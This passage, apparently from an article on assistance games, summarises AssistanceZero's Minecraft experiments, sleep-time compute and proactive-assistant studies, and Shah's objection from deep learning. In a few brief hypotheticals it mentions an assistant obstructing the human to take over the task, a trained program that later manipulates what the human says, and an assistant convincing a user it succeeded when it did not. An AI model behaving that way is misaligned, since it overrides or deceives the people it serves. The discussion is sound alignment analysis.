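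A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), failed at this game. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what reward it earns, but here both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. The network therefore has four outputs:

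- how promising each action is;
- how much reward to expect from the present situation;
- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- what the human is likely to do next.

The search uses the last two outputs to simulate the future. With 1,100 cells and ten block types, the network's belief about the goal takes 11,000 probabilities, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. But separate probabilities for each cell can't represent the belief that the walls are either all stone or all wood, although the network can change its prediction for every wall once the human places the first block.

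The assistant also needs a model of the human, πᴴ. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with an expert player assisting in half of them. A model that only imitated these people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, while models that only maximised reward built too fast and predicted badly. The best assistants were trained with a human model that combined the two approaches, using imitation to guide a search for rewarding actions.

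The next table compares assistants that worked with this simulated human. One alternative learned to predict human building actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other received further training to imitate the expert assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
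| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a trial, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, and then alone and with three different assistants in random order. Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

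These results show that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals can be tractable if the goals have a regular structure and training examples are available. Minecraft is still a convenient case, because the reward is a count of correct blocks, and most human goals are harder for a designer to score.

### Language models that prepare for a request

A language model can prepare for a request without acting on the world. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes letting a model work on a document or problem before anyone asks a question about it. In one example, the model first learns only the rules of a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. It can then work out which stack sizes favour which player before it is asked how many sizes up to 2,024 let the second player win.

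In their notation, the model turns the context c into a more useful context c′ during idle time:

S(c) → c′

When the query q arrives, the model uses c′ and a small computing budget b to produce the answer a:

T_b(q, c′) → a

The model is prompted to draw conclusions that may be useful later, so its predictions about likely questions serve as an implicit prior.

On school and competition mathematics, preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. The total computation per question depends on how often the model can reuse its notes. With ten questions about the same context, the average per question fell by a factor of 2.5, if computation while a user waits counts ten times as much as computation in idle time.

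The gains were larger for questions easier to predict from the context. When the models had a large budget for answering, preparation sometimes made the results slightly worse, possibly because the notes contained distracting material. Such preparation is easy to undo, but it can still do harm if the model relies on it too much.

*IdleSpec* (2026) reports such harm in agents that wait for the results of searches and programs. With one small model, sleep-time compute lowered average accuracy from 33.2% to 29.4%. In the paper's alternative, the model drafts several plans while it waits, some in case the current step succeeds and others in case it fails. When the result arrives, the model can use the drafts or ignore them. This method raised accuracy to 40.0%. Drafting plans worked better than summarising or reviewing progress, because a plan can have different branches for different results.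 The robot's plan to add whichever filling Alice names branches in the same way.

In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much good predictions contribute. Their system, ProAct, uses past conversations to predict what a user will need. After scheduling a project review, for example, it may collect material for slides. It scores each predicted need for relevance, timeliness, gaps in its knowledge and added value, and researches those that score high enough. It then decides whether to interrupt the user with the result, save it for a later reply or store it silently.

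Across 200 simulated conversations, ProAct reduced the turns needed to cover the user's essential needs by 14.8%, from 8.11 to 6.91. A version that did background research without predicting needs reduced them by only 0.9%, although it used more than 60% as much extra computation as ProAct. Working during idle time therefore helps little without a reasonable idea of what the user will want. Hu and colleagues used invented scenarios and a language model as the judge, and they caution that unwanted suggestions could make a real assistant worse.

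Companies have started to offer assistants of this kind, with mixed success. OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily briefing from ChatGPT, in September 2025. Dutchcowboys' *Dagelijkse Pulse-briefing van ChatGPT stopt binnen nu en twee weken* reported its withdrawal after little more than half a year. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had announced a proactive agent, which was not yet widely available.

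### The objection from deep learning

Shah considers assistance games a very good framework but doesn't work on them, mainly because they don't seem to offer a solution if advanced AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. Deep learning amounts to a search for a program that performs well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To be safe in the way the theory describes, this program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason like the optimal player of an assistance game.

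Suppose one program treats the human's announcement as evidence about the true reward, and another maximises whatever reward function the human announces. If neither can influence the human during training, both go to the room the human names, so training can't distinguish them. They behave differently only if they later find a way to influence what the human says.

The same difficulty arises when a designer trains a network on any other objective, because the designer still sees only the network's behaviour. Shah notes that attempts to solve it lead back to many of the questions other alignment researchers already study. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

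AssistanceZero offers a partial reply, because it is built to predict the goal and use that prediction in a search over plans. However, when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well with a simulated human, building 27.3% of the house without search and 27.0% with it. The network had learned to choose good actions directly, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it does so by reasoning about what the human wants. It also succeeded with real people and new houses, so its behaviour generalises to some extent, but these conditions were still fairly close to those in training.

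Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models on assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with the user over many turns, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less to gain from merely convincing the user that it had succeeded. This would improve the training reward, but it wouldn't answer Shah's objection, since two programs could still behave alike in every training conversation and differ afterwards.
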